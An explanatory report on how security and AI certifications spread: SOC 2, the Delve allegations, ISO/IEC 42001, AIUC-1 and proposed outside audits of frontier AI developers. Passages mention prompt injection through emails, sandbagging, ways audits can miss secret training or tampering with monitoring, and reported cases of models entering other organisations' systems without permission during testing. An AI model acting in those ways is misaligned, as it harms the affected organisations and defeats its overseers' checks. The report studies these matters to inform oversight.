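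Large companies wanted SOC 2 reports because they were handing data to outside software firms whose security they could not inspect, and because one report could replace many separate questionnaires. McKenzie explains how demand then spread through supply chains. A company preparing for its own audit often lists as a control that all its suppliers have SOC 2 reports. To prove this, it asks every supplier for one, including those that pose little risk, because it is easier to show an auditor a complete list than to explain why some reports are missing. Each supplier that gets a report may then ask its own suppliers for reports.

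The obligations in American health privacy law spread in much the same way. A hospital must contractually require any billing company that sees patient records to protect them, and the billing company must require the same of its subcontractors. The law mandates each of these contracts, whereas SOC 2 depends on each company asking its own suppliers for the audit its customers asked of it.

Purchasing software now lets a buyer tick a box to ask every supplier for a security audit report before paying it, so the request takes almost no effort. McKenzie was recently asked for a report for his own small company, and doubts that anyone involved in hiring him knew about the request. Start-ups may now be asked for one during their first sizeable sale, even if it is only a $15,000 trial with another start-up.

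Suppose a newly audited software company has 40 suppliers, half of them have no audit report, and one in ten of those gets one because the company asked. That adds two audited firms, each of which will ask its own suppliers. The spread slows as reports become common. Once three quarters of suppliers have one, a company with 40 suppliers brings in only one new firm, and after that each round of new audits is smaller than the last.

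The British contract rule behind Cyber Essentials never spread certification from supplier to supplier in this way, probably because most of the suppliers it covered buy little from firms that handle sensitive data. Software companies, by contrast, buy mainly from other software companies.

SOC 2 comes closer than the earlier schemes to spreading without a powerful sponsor. It had no funder, and no law required it, although a 2002 American law on companies' financial controls had made accountants' reports on suppliers more familiar. It did have large buyers. McKenzie says that SOC reports were at first mostly a matter for the Fortune 500, the biggest American companies. But those buyers acted separately, each for its own reasons, and demand kept growing among start-ups too small to sponsor it.

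### How many companies take part

SOC 2 has clearly succeeded, but its spread is hard to measure because companies usually send their reports privately to customers who ask, and no public register lists them. The revenue of companies that sell software for preparing the audits gives an indirect indication. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI*, a piece of investor research, puts 2025 revenue at about $220 million for Vanta and $98 million for its rival Drata. If customers paid an average of $15,000 a year, the two companies would have about 21,000 customers in total.

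That points to tens of thousands of audited companies, but the estimate is rough because the average price is a guess, some customers buy the software for other standards, and many large companies prepare for audits without it. There is also no agreed count of the companies that could need a report, so the share that have been audited can't be calculated.

The closest international equivalent is ISO/IEC 27001, a standard for managing information security, which does lead to a pass-or-fail certificate. ISO's yearly survey of certifiers counted about 71,500 valid certificates worldwide at the end of 2022, roughly double the number three years earlier. The total depends on which certifiers reply, so small changes mean little. Cyber Essentials now has about two thirds as many holders in Britain alone, but its certificate is much cheaper and requires much less.

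### When the audited company pays

The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, just as bond issuers choose and pay rating agencies. With SOC 2, the customer may not mind this arrangement. If it needs a report from every supplier to pass its own audit, it can file the reports without reading them, and a superficial report will meet that need as well as a thorough one.

The supplier then has good reason to look for a cheap, fast audit. A start-up that needs a report to win a $15,000 trial can't sensibly spend $15,000 on it unless it expects the report to win other sales too.

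SOC 2 has real safeguards. Only licensed accounting firms may issue the reports, and AICPA's rules require the auditor to be independent of the company, design its own tests and reach its own conclusions. A customer who does read the report can see what the auditor tested. PCI DSS has the same conflict of interest, since large merchants hire their own assessors, but the banks at least face penalties if the assessment is wrong. A customer that accepts a poor SOC 2 report usually finds out only if its supplier is hacked.

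### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused Delve, an American start-up, of selling reports with almost nothing to support them. Delve's software prepares companies for SOC 2 and other audits, and investors had valued the company at $300 million. The author worked for one of Delve's customers and drew on hundreds of draft reports from a spreadsheet that had been open to the public (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

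DeepDelver alleges that the drafts already contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before customers had filled in the details of their own systems. Batches of more than 100 drafts had identical wording, and a grammar correction made in August 2025 appeared in all later drafts. One draft of an auditor's report contained nonsense that someone had typed into a form, such as "sdf". The software also offered customers ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened. By DeepDelver's count, more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months went to one of two audit firms, which allegedly signed what they were given.

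DeepDelver's employer paid a price consistent with the incentive. It was first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2 but ended up paying $6,000, which also covered an ISO/IEC 27001 audit and a security test.

Delve denied the allegations. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, it attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, compared itself to tax software and said it had "never signed an audit report". The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that on 3 April Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" built on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. Infinity Compliance reports that one founder apologised a day later for failings during rapid growth and offered every customer a free new audit. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

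Templates could well explain why many companies describe the same controls in the same words. They explain identical test results poorly, because companies differ in how many staff leave and what goes wrong. Delve's point about signatures, if correct, mostly shifts the blame to the auditors. McKenzie finds the allegations credible, though he discloses that Delve's competitor Vanta has advertised on his podcast. DeepDelver remains anonymous, and the allegations are still unproven.

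Several well-known Delve customers, including the software company Lovable, said they would move to rival platforms, so a report's source can matter to buyers once a scandal is public. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed reports may be liable, which gives them a reason to read future reports. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the whole market to the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron fraud. However, RISCPoint sells compliance services and benefits if buyers distrust cheap competitors.

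### The accountants' proposals

In October 2026 AICPA proposed revising the criteria that auditors use for SOC 2. The revision would merge overlapping criteria, drop unnecessary ones and make reports easier to read, according to *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026). It would also add points about AI, such as whether a company monitors its models and guards against tampering with their training data. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria would apply to audits starting on or after 31 December 2027. Also in October, AICPA backed a separate certificate for AI systems. A second SOC 2 proposal, in November, covers how reports should describe a company's systems, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

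Clearer reports would help customers who read them. But the criteria only govern what an auditor examines. Other AICPA standards set the rules on auditor independence. Under the new criteria, the audited company would still choose and pay its auditor.

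## AI certificates for business buyers

Companies that buy AI can now ask their suppliers for two main certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how a company manages its AI. AIUC-1, from an American start-up, covers how a particular AI agent behaves. An agent is a program that can act for its user, for example by sending emails or changing files. Both certificates target the kind of customer that made SOC 2 spread. Several earlier AI labels largely targeted the public, and few companies adopted them.

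### Labels for the public

In 2019 Malta's government launched what it called the world's first national AI certification programme. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority, a state agency that already ran a scheme for blockchain software, would check AI systems whose developers applied. Malta has just over half a million people, and no larger country made the Maltese certificate a condition of selling AI. The agency now helps enforce the EU's AI Act in Malta.

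The IEEE, an international association of engineers, began designing an ethics certificate for AI in 2018 and now calls it CertifAIEd. Assessors examine one AI system at a time for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. Vienna's municipal services company received an early certificate for software that sorted customers' emails.

Danish business associations and the national consumer council launched the D-seal in 2021, with money from an industry foundation and help from the government. It covers IT security and the responsible use of data, with additional requirements for companies that use AI. In early 2022, a Geneva foundation supported by large companies such as Swisscom launched the Swiss Digital Trust Label. To award it, an outside auditor checks a single digital service against 35 criteria, some of which concern automated decisions.

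The early labels had government support, foundation money and the backing of well-known companies. None of these backers made a label a condition of doing business, and only a tiny fraction of the companies that could apply hold one.

The founders had some reason to expect public interest. In 2023 Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues at the University of Basel surveyed 302 people, chosen to match the wider population, and found that a certification label raised their trust in an AI system and their willingness to use it. The effect was larger when the system made high-stakes decisions. In separate interviews with 12 people, the label eased worries about personal data more than worries about how well the system worked.

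But these were survey answers, not purchases. People who trust a label may also trust a lax one just as much, as with privacy seals.

The newest marks for the public label work as made by a person rather than a machine. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a Human Authored mark for books in 2025. Not By AI, an older project, offers badges for work that is at least 90% human-made. By 2026 several such marks were competing, with different definitions of "human". They rely heavily on the creator's word, because nobody can reliably tell from a finished text whether a chatbot helped write it. That invites adverse selection, since a novelist who secretly used a chatbot has as much to gain from the mark as one who didn't.

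### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic design as the ISO standards for quality and information security. According to Anda Bologa, writing for the think tank CEPA, its main requirements are that a company assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor how its systems perform and respond when something goes wrong.

The certificate does not show that the company's AI is accurate, fair or hard to misuse. A company whose chatbot often gives wrong answers could pass if it had measured the errors, decided how many it would accept and put someone in charge of reducing them. Without the paperwork, a company would fail even if its chatbot were excellent.

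Two certified companies may also have promised different things. The standard has a list of 38 controls, and each company writes a document, the Statement of Applicability, that says which of them apply to it and why it has left out the others. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) advises buyers to ask for this document, because the certificate itself doesn't show what the company excluded. (Tesseract is a consultancy that sells checks of such claims.)

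The certificate may also cover only part of a company. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was the first major cloud provider to announce one, in November 2024. According to AWS, it covered four services, including Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A start-up does not become certified by building a product on Bedrock.

Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic have also obtained certificates. Each can use one certificate to answer a question that thousands of business customers would otherwise ask separately. They also already had security certificates and compliance staff, which makes another management standard cheaper to meet. The firms that got certified early were therefore probably those with the lowest costs relative to what they stood to gain.

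### Who checks the certifiers

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and companies could buy certificates at once. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets out what a competent certifier must be able to do, did not appear until July 2025, about 19 months later. ISO (2025) describes it as a set of requirements added to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems.

Some certifiers gained accreditation during the gap, but accreditation bodies had to judge them against the general rules. The American body ANAB accredited Schellman, a cybersecurity auditor, in September 2024, and its Dutch counterpart accredited the British Standards Institution (BSI) that December. In November 2025, BSI (2025) announced that it was the first certifier accredited for the standard by UKAS, the British body. Other certifiers have since gained accreditation, including Bureau Veritas, which has Italian accreditation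 according to its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026).

The new rules bar certifiers from selling their ISO/IEC 42001 clients advice on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, according to a clause quoted in the *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026) from NABCB, India's national accreditation board. This addresses one conflict of interest, in which a certifier designs a company's system and then passes it. But the company still chooses and pays its certifier, as it does with SOC 2.

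ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* describes worries about a "wild west" of unchecked firms advertising AI audits. The worries come from an announcement by BSI, which, as an accredited certifier, benefits when buyers distrust unaccredited ones. But buyers will struggle to check a certifier. In August 2026, nine months after BSI's announcement, Tesseract searched UKAS's public register of 2,921 accredited organisations and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001. Buyers can confirm a certificate in the international database of certificates, but they can't list all those a given certifier has issued.

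### How many companies hold it

AI certificates are hard to count. An anonymous online guide put the number of certified AI companies at about 16 in mid-2025 and the worldwide total at just over 100 in late January 2026. In April, BSI (2026) said only that a small number of organisations had been certified. *Among the Giants* (2026), Aventra Group's announcement of its own certificate, put the total at fewer than 400 that October. The Malaysian technology company had a reason to make its certificate sound rare, so the true figure may well be higher.

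If 400 is roughly right, there is one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for about every 180 information security certificates that certifiers had issued by the end of 2022. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* should provide better figures. It counts accredited certificates valid on 31 December 2025 and is the first edition of the yearly survey to include ISO/IEC 42001. It leaves out unaccredited certificates, which could be numerous in a market this new.

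BSI's own research found that 26% of business leaders worldwide said their organisations were taking steps to align with the standard. "Taking steps" is easy to claim and can mean anything from reading a summary to hiring a consultant. The gap between that share and a few hundred certificates suggests that many companies find the standard useful as a guide but have no customer who requires the audit.

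Some do have such customers. Aventra says the certificate lets its clients skip security and legal reviews that can take months. This is advertising, but the same benefit made SOC 2 attractive, and it doesn't depend on the public having heard of the standard.

European law may lead companies to adopt a different standard. In July 2026 the European standards bodies published the first standard designed to help companies comply with the AI Act. It covers how makers of high-risk AI organise their quality controls. Once the European Commission formally recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the Act's requirements that it covers. This presumption is a stronger benefit than a GDPR certificate brings, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't offer it. Bologa expects many companies to adopt both standards, which small suppliers may struggle to afford. The incentive to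 adopt the European standard is weak for now, because the EU has postponed some of the Act's most demanding duties until 2027 and 2028.

### AIUC-1 and AI agents

A business that lets an AI agent read its emails and issue refunds wants to know whether the agent can resist attacks, as well as whether the supplier has a good risk policy. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in an email and the agent might follow them, which is known as prompt injection. Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 42001 tests for this directly.

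The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1 in 2025 to fill this gap. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society.

A supplier that wants the certificate chooses which of its agents to submit and picks an auditor from AIUC's approved list. The auditor collects evidence and writes a report. AIUC does the technical testing, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make the agent misbehave. AIUC then issues the certificate. Auditors return each year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter in between.

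The quarterly retests matter because, unlike a fridge with the Energy Star mark, an agent can change after it is certified: its supplier can replace the AI model inside it overnight. Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects only the yearly audit, so he advises buyers to ask for the latest retest too. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, according to an anonymous online guide to AIUC-1.

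The same guide reports that the tests of UiPath, a company that automates office work, covered more than 2,000 risk scenarios. That number is reassuring only if the attacks in those scenarios are as good as those of real criminals, whose methods keep improving. Testing is also less thorough in some areas. Zeltser points out that documents alone can satisfy some controls in the safety and society domains.

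| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | A company's controls over customers' data | How a company manages its AI | One AI agent |
| Who writes the rules | The accountants' institute, AICPA | ISO and its sister body, the IEC | AIUC |
| Who approves the auditors | Public licensing of accountants | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Who runs the tests | The auditor | The certifier | AIUC |
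| What the customer sees | A detailed report | A certificate | A certificate, and a report on request |

### Who has it

According to KPMG, holders of the AIUC-1 certificate include the legal AI company Harvey, the coding tools Cursor and Lovable, and the customer service agent Fin. KPMG was the first of the four biggest accounting firms to have an agent certified. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI to auditors, announced its certificate in May. BlackLine, which makes accounting software, joined in November, according to *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026).

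Almost every announcement contains the word "first". ElevenLabs was the first voice AI company to be certified, Fieldguide the first platform for audit and advice, and BlackLine the first "agentic financial operations platform". The scheme is probably small if new members can still be the first in their category. Publicity is one reason to join early, since a company can get it from a certificate that few customers have asked for.

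Lovable was also one of the customers that left Delve, the start-up accused of selling empty SOC 2 reports, so it has a particular interest in a certificate that involves real tests.

AIUC has tried to recruit buyers as well as suppliers. More than 250 security leaders from the thousand largest American companies belong to a consortium that helps shape its standard, AIUC-1. If their companies required AIUC-1 in contracts, most firms selling AI agents to large businesses would soon need it, but helping to shape the standard doesn't commit a company to require it.

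The number of auditors is growing slowly. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor on 3 February, and Sensiba (2026), an American accounting firm, gained full approval on 4 November. Sensiba said earlier that companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate have a head start because the two sets of controls overlap in governance and data security. This overlap lowers the cost of the second certificate for those companies.

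### One company in four roles

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for the agents that pass. Zeltser cites another security specialist, Zack Korman, who argues that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Each certificate brings a possible insurance customer, so AIUC gains from passing agents. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

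AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money when a certified agent causes damage. Rating agencies had no such exposure. This is a reasonable argument, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC keeps, and young insurance companies commonly pass most of the risk to larger ones. Premiums also arrive immediately, while serious losses may be rare and come years later. By then, a start-up that grew quickly by being lenient might already have been sold.

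Zeltser's other concerns would apply even if AIUC sold no insurance. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what to submit, and a vague description can leave out the version a customer uses. Suppliers also choose their auditors, which creates the same risk of leniency as in SOC 2.

In October 2026 AIUC gained a partner with much more authority, the accountants' institute AICPA. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two launched a joint offering, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

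The partnership could spread AIUC-1 much faster than AIUC could alone. Tens of thousands of companies probably already pay for SOC 2 audits, and a supplier can add an AI review to an audit it has already scheduled more easily than it can arrange a separate one. Customers who collect SOC 2 reports will see the results without having to learn a new name. But the combined product also has SOC 2's main weakness, which is that many of those customers file the reports unread.

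The AICPA's proposed SOC 2 criteria might also reduce the need for AIUC-1. They include points about monitoring AI models, so a customer with modest worries may decide that an ordinary SOC 2 report is enough.

### Fire insurers and AI insurers

AIUC's founders point to Underwriters Laboratories as a model. In the 1890s electric lighting was new, bad wiring started fires, and ordinary fire insurance paid for the damage. William Merrill, an electrical engineer who had inspected installations at the Chicago world's fair of 1893, persuaded local insurers to pay for a small testing laboratory. The national association of fire insurers later backed it. Insurers and city inspectors relied on the laboratory's lists of tested products, so manufacturers of switches and fuses had a strong reason to get their products listed. Manufacturers' fees eventually supported the laboratory.

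Insurers were able to sponsor certification because they were already paying for fire damage. Many insurers are trying to avoid paying for damage caused by AI. New standard wording from Verisk, whose forms many American insurers use, took effect in January 2026 and lets insurers exclude damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An insurer that has excluded AI losses saves nothing when its customers' AI gets safer, so it has no reason to promote a certificate.

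Other insurers are starting to cover AI risks. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit cover for AI to its intellectual property policy in September, as part of a rollout it announced in June (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Claims may already be common. *Insurance moves* (Bolivar, 2026) reports that one in five insured customers has filed a claim related to AI, though this could include cases where the customer's own AI system didn't fail, such as a fraud in which a criminal used AI to imitate an executive's voice.

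Exclusions might help AIUC, which sells AI cover, by giving companies that lose this cover from their ordinary policies a reason to buy it separately. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, reports that AIUC has raised $40 million on the idea that customers hold back from AI because they don't trust it, and argues that nobody can use an agent that nobody will insure. But businesses began using AI agents widely before this kind of insurance was common, so many evidently accept the risk themselves.

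An insurance discount is unlikely to cover the cost of a certificate. Suppose a software company pays $50,000 a year to insure its AI agent, and the insurer expects to pay out $30,000 of that in claims. If certified agents cause a fifth less damage, the insurer can cut the price by $6,000 and be no worse off. An audit that includes quarterly test attacks on the agent could easily cost more.

Insurers give companies a far stronger reason to get certified if they refuse to cover uncertified agents at all. If customers also won't sign without proof of insurance, the certificate is worth as much to a company as all its business with those customers. Mortgage lenders create this kind of demand for fire insurance by requiring borrowers to insure the building, but few customers yet require their suppliers to insure AI agents.

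The fire insurers had two further advantages. Many companies shared one laboratory that didn't sell insurance itself, whereas AIUC runs both businesses. A fuse that passed a laboratory test would also behave much the same in any building, but an agent that passed its tests may behave differently when a customer connects it to other software or an attacker finds a new trick.

Still, the analogy holds for scale. One certified agent can serve thousands of customers, just as one approved switch design could go into thousands of buildings, so testing costs little per customer.

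### Britain's roadmap

The British government supports the firms that check AI, without asking anyone to buy their services. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) estimates that 524 companies sold AI assurance in Britain in 2024 and added £1.01 billion to the economy. It forecasts £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes the barriers to using AI. That would be almost nineteenfold growth, and the forecast deserves caution. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* (2026) repeated it but also quoted a director of the trade association techUK who expected the market to grow sixfold.

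The government was mainly concerned about the quality of the checking. No UKAS-accredited organisation was issuing certificates of competence in AI assurance, and the government cited research suggesting that up to 38% of tools for governing AI may use measurements that could do harm. Audited companies were also reluctant to show outsiders their data and models.

The roadmap considered three remedies: certifying the people who do the checking, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the people because technical standards for AI were too immature to support the other two. Certifying AI products was outside its scope.

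The government planned four actions: a consortium to build a profession, a description of the skills it needs, a map of the information auditors need from their clients, and an £11 million fund for new ways of testing highly capable AI. The fund equals about 1% of the market's estimated size. The consortium started work in June 2026 for an initial year, under BCS, the professional body for IT. Its members include UKAS and BSI, and one of its tasks is a voluntary code of ethics.

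By late September most of this work was still in progress, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The government had expected the fund to open for applications in the spring, but techUK was still asking what the fund should prioritise "as it opens". The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement, which should help different auditors get comparable results.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which an outside team interviews everyone involved with an AI system, from managers to the people it affects, and scores both how the organisation built the system and how well it works. The researchers tried the process on a large company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, then interviewed six experts, who were broadly positive. Their own trials can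 show that the process is workable, but not that companies would pay for it when no customer or regulator requires it.

None of the four actions in the British roadmap makes buyers want a certificate. Better-trained auditors make a certificate more believable, which helps once buyers want one. The government could create demand directly by writing ISO/IEC 42001 into some of its own contracts, as it did with Cyber Essentials in 2014.

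TechUK thinks private demand for AI assurance is emerging. It reports that investors want evidence of assurance before investing, that insurers consider it when deciding what to cover, and that purchasing teams increasingly write AI governance into contracts. Its members include companies that sell assurance services, so it has an interest in reporting such demand. If it is right, the next ISO Survey, covering certificates valid at the end of 2026, should show a steep rise in AI certificates.

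## Outside audits of frontier AI developers

An AI agent with an AIUC-1 certificate usually runs on a model that another company built. That company may hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but this covers how it manages AI, not how dangerous its models are. Frontier AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly test their own models for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and decide which results to publish.

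An outside audit would let someone other than the developer check its safety practices. In January 2026, such audits were mainly a proposal in a research paper. By December, six companies had promised the White House that they would each hire an external auditor, but no one had settled who would qualify as one.

### What an auditor would check

The most detailed proposal for outside audits is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits. His co-authors come from more than 20 organisations, including some that already test models. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best.

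The auditor would check whether a developer's claims are true, for example that it tested a model before releasing it. The auditor would also judge the developer's practices against its own safety policy, the law and good industry practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

An audit of one product can be accurate and still mislead. An auditor may find that a company's public chatbot refuses to write malicious software, while the company's engineers use a stronger model internally, with fewer filters and access to more systems. The company may give the chatbot a new tool or loosen a filter a week after the audit. Thieves may copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without filters. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help carry it out as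 an agent, through a series of steps that each look harmless.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, so if a company's declared projects account for only part of the computing power it used, it may have trained a model without telling the auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

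The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They range from the lowest, where the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust, to the highest, where the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
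| AAL-2 | Months at least | Some of the model's inner workings, training logs, records of computing use, and staff in several departments | Secret training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

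*Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain.*

An AAL-1 auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This wouldn't show that the model can't help, because a more skilled tester might have got further in the same time. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests, check that the company followed its release rules, and look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

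Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was already possible and AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 and AAL-4 need tools that don't exist yet, such as tamper-proof records of what each chip has been doing. Beyond ordinary regulation, Brundage and colleagues propose using AAL-4 to check that the United States and China are both keeping to an agreement on AI safety.

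They also want audit findings to expire. A company's management changes slowly, so they think a deep check once or twice a year is enough. A new model or a serious incident should trigger its own review, and automated monitoring should detect smaller changes in between. If a company changed a model substantially, the earlier finding would lapse until the auditor had reviewed the changed model. Cyber Essentials certificates, by contrast, last a year even if the firm changes its computer systems during that time.

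### Why a developer might agree

For a company with $10 billion in yearly revenue, a $1 million audit costs 0.01% of that, so the fee is unlikely to deter a large developer. Staff time, delayed releases and the risk of leaking trade secrets probably matter more.

Brundage and colleagues expect audits to help developers win business customers and government contracts, and to find faults before they cause expensive accidents. A developer in court could also use a good audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. Insurers might offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. Without audits, careless developers can make the same safety claims as careful ones while spending less on safety, which is a form of adverse selection.

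An audit could also hurt a developer in court. If an auditor warned about a weakness and the developer released the model anyway, a victim's lawyers would want the report as evidence. A developer with good reason to worry about what an auditor might find therefore has an incentive to avoid an audit.

The commercial benefit is also uncertain. Many businesses already buy these developers' models without such audits, which means few of them can be requiring one. Some developers hardly sell to businesses at all. Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence, which does not prioritise selling products, and accept that markets alone may not be enough. They want governments to require audits when they buy AI for high-stakes uses such as health and defence.

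### Who pays the evaluators

AVERI relies on donations. Fortune reported in January 2026 that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million. The donors included Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder; AIUC, the company behind AIUC-1; and some current and former employees of frontier developers.

Some of the proposal's supporters would gain if companies adopted it, though that doesn't make it wrong. Two co-authors work at AIUC, and others work at METR and Apollo Research, which already evaluate models for developers. But the proposal would also constrain such firms, for example by limiting how much an auditor can earn from one client.

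The organisations that test frontier models get their money from philanthropy and payments by developers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. Governments pay for their own testers. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller.

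Even an unpaid evaluator has a reason to be lenient, because it needs the developer's permission to see anything confidential. If it publishes a harsh report, it may not get early access to the next model.

At the end of 2025, most evaluators could only send a model questions and read the answers, just as customers could. Contracts were private, and developers could influence when an evaluator tested a model and what it could publish. Some developers reported outside tests without naming the testers. Evaluators usually tested a model once, and developers often updated it afterwards without asking them to test it again. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any developer's safety culture and no outside testing of a Chinese model before its release.

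Other outside checks went better. METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might sabotage work, and Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR also read the unredacted version of a safety document that a developer had published with redactions, and could then tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Outside checks can therefore improve a model even when the developer has invited them, though these examples all come from developers that were willing to do so.

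A mature audit market would need more auditors. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside evaluation of frontier AI, and many of the experts who could join them own shares in the companies they would audit.

Auditors of frontier AI developers also have very few potential clients. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. A firm that earned all its income equally from six developers would get about 17% from each. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay within the 15% limit and ten to stay within the 10% limit. Large accounting firms could easily meet either limit because they have thousands of other clients, but a specialist non-profit could not unless it had enough donations.

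### The White House accord

The American government's approach in 2026 began with an executive order on voluntary government testing of AI models, which President Trump signed in June. Officials did not publish the framework that followed, so outsiders can't see what the tests cover or what counts as a pass. As a result, a customer can't learn much from hearing that a model has been through the tests.

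Several incidents then raised the pressure on developers. By September Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission during testing, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. A class action accuses OpenAI of breaking computer crime law over a hack of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, writes that The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff's security concerns months earlier. An AAL-2 audit might have found such a problem, because the auditor would have interviewed staff and checked whether the company followed its own rules.

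On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the White House also calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later government statements list as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both train their own models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

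*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks in the two-page accord. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

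The accord requires less of the auditor than Brundage and colleagues recommend. The auditor judges whether the company's controls work, much as an accountant does in a SOC 2 audit, but doesn't have to look for undeclared models or publish anything.

Companies face no penalty for breaking their commitments under the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start, and its text leaves open turning the measures into law later.

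The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers, as it did when TRUSTe skipped its promised yearly checks. It could bring a similar case against a developer that advertised an independent audit and never had one. A vague or superficial audit would be much harder to punish, because the accord doesn't define a good audit.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, focuses on this gap. The accord doesn't say who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator could help a developer design its controls and then approve them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out of the audit. Avani Desai runs Schellman, an AIUC-1 auditor, and strict qualifications would favour such firms. But the criticism is easy to confirm from the accord's terms, and Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers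 should too* (2026) makes much the same point to employers who buy AI.

### The December timetable

The accord had no dates, but officials from the administration's AI task force met the six signatories on 3 December and agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| By | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| The end of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over model safety |
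| The end of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| The end of 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for its technical safety controls |
| The end of January 2027 | Bring in minimum internal standards for those controls |
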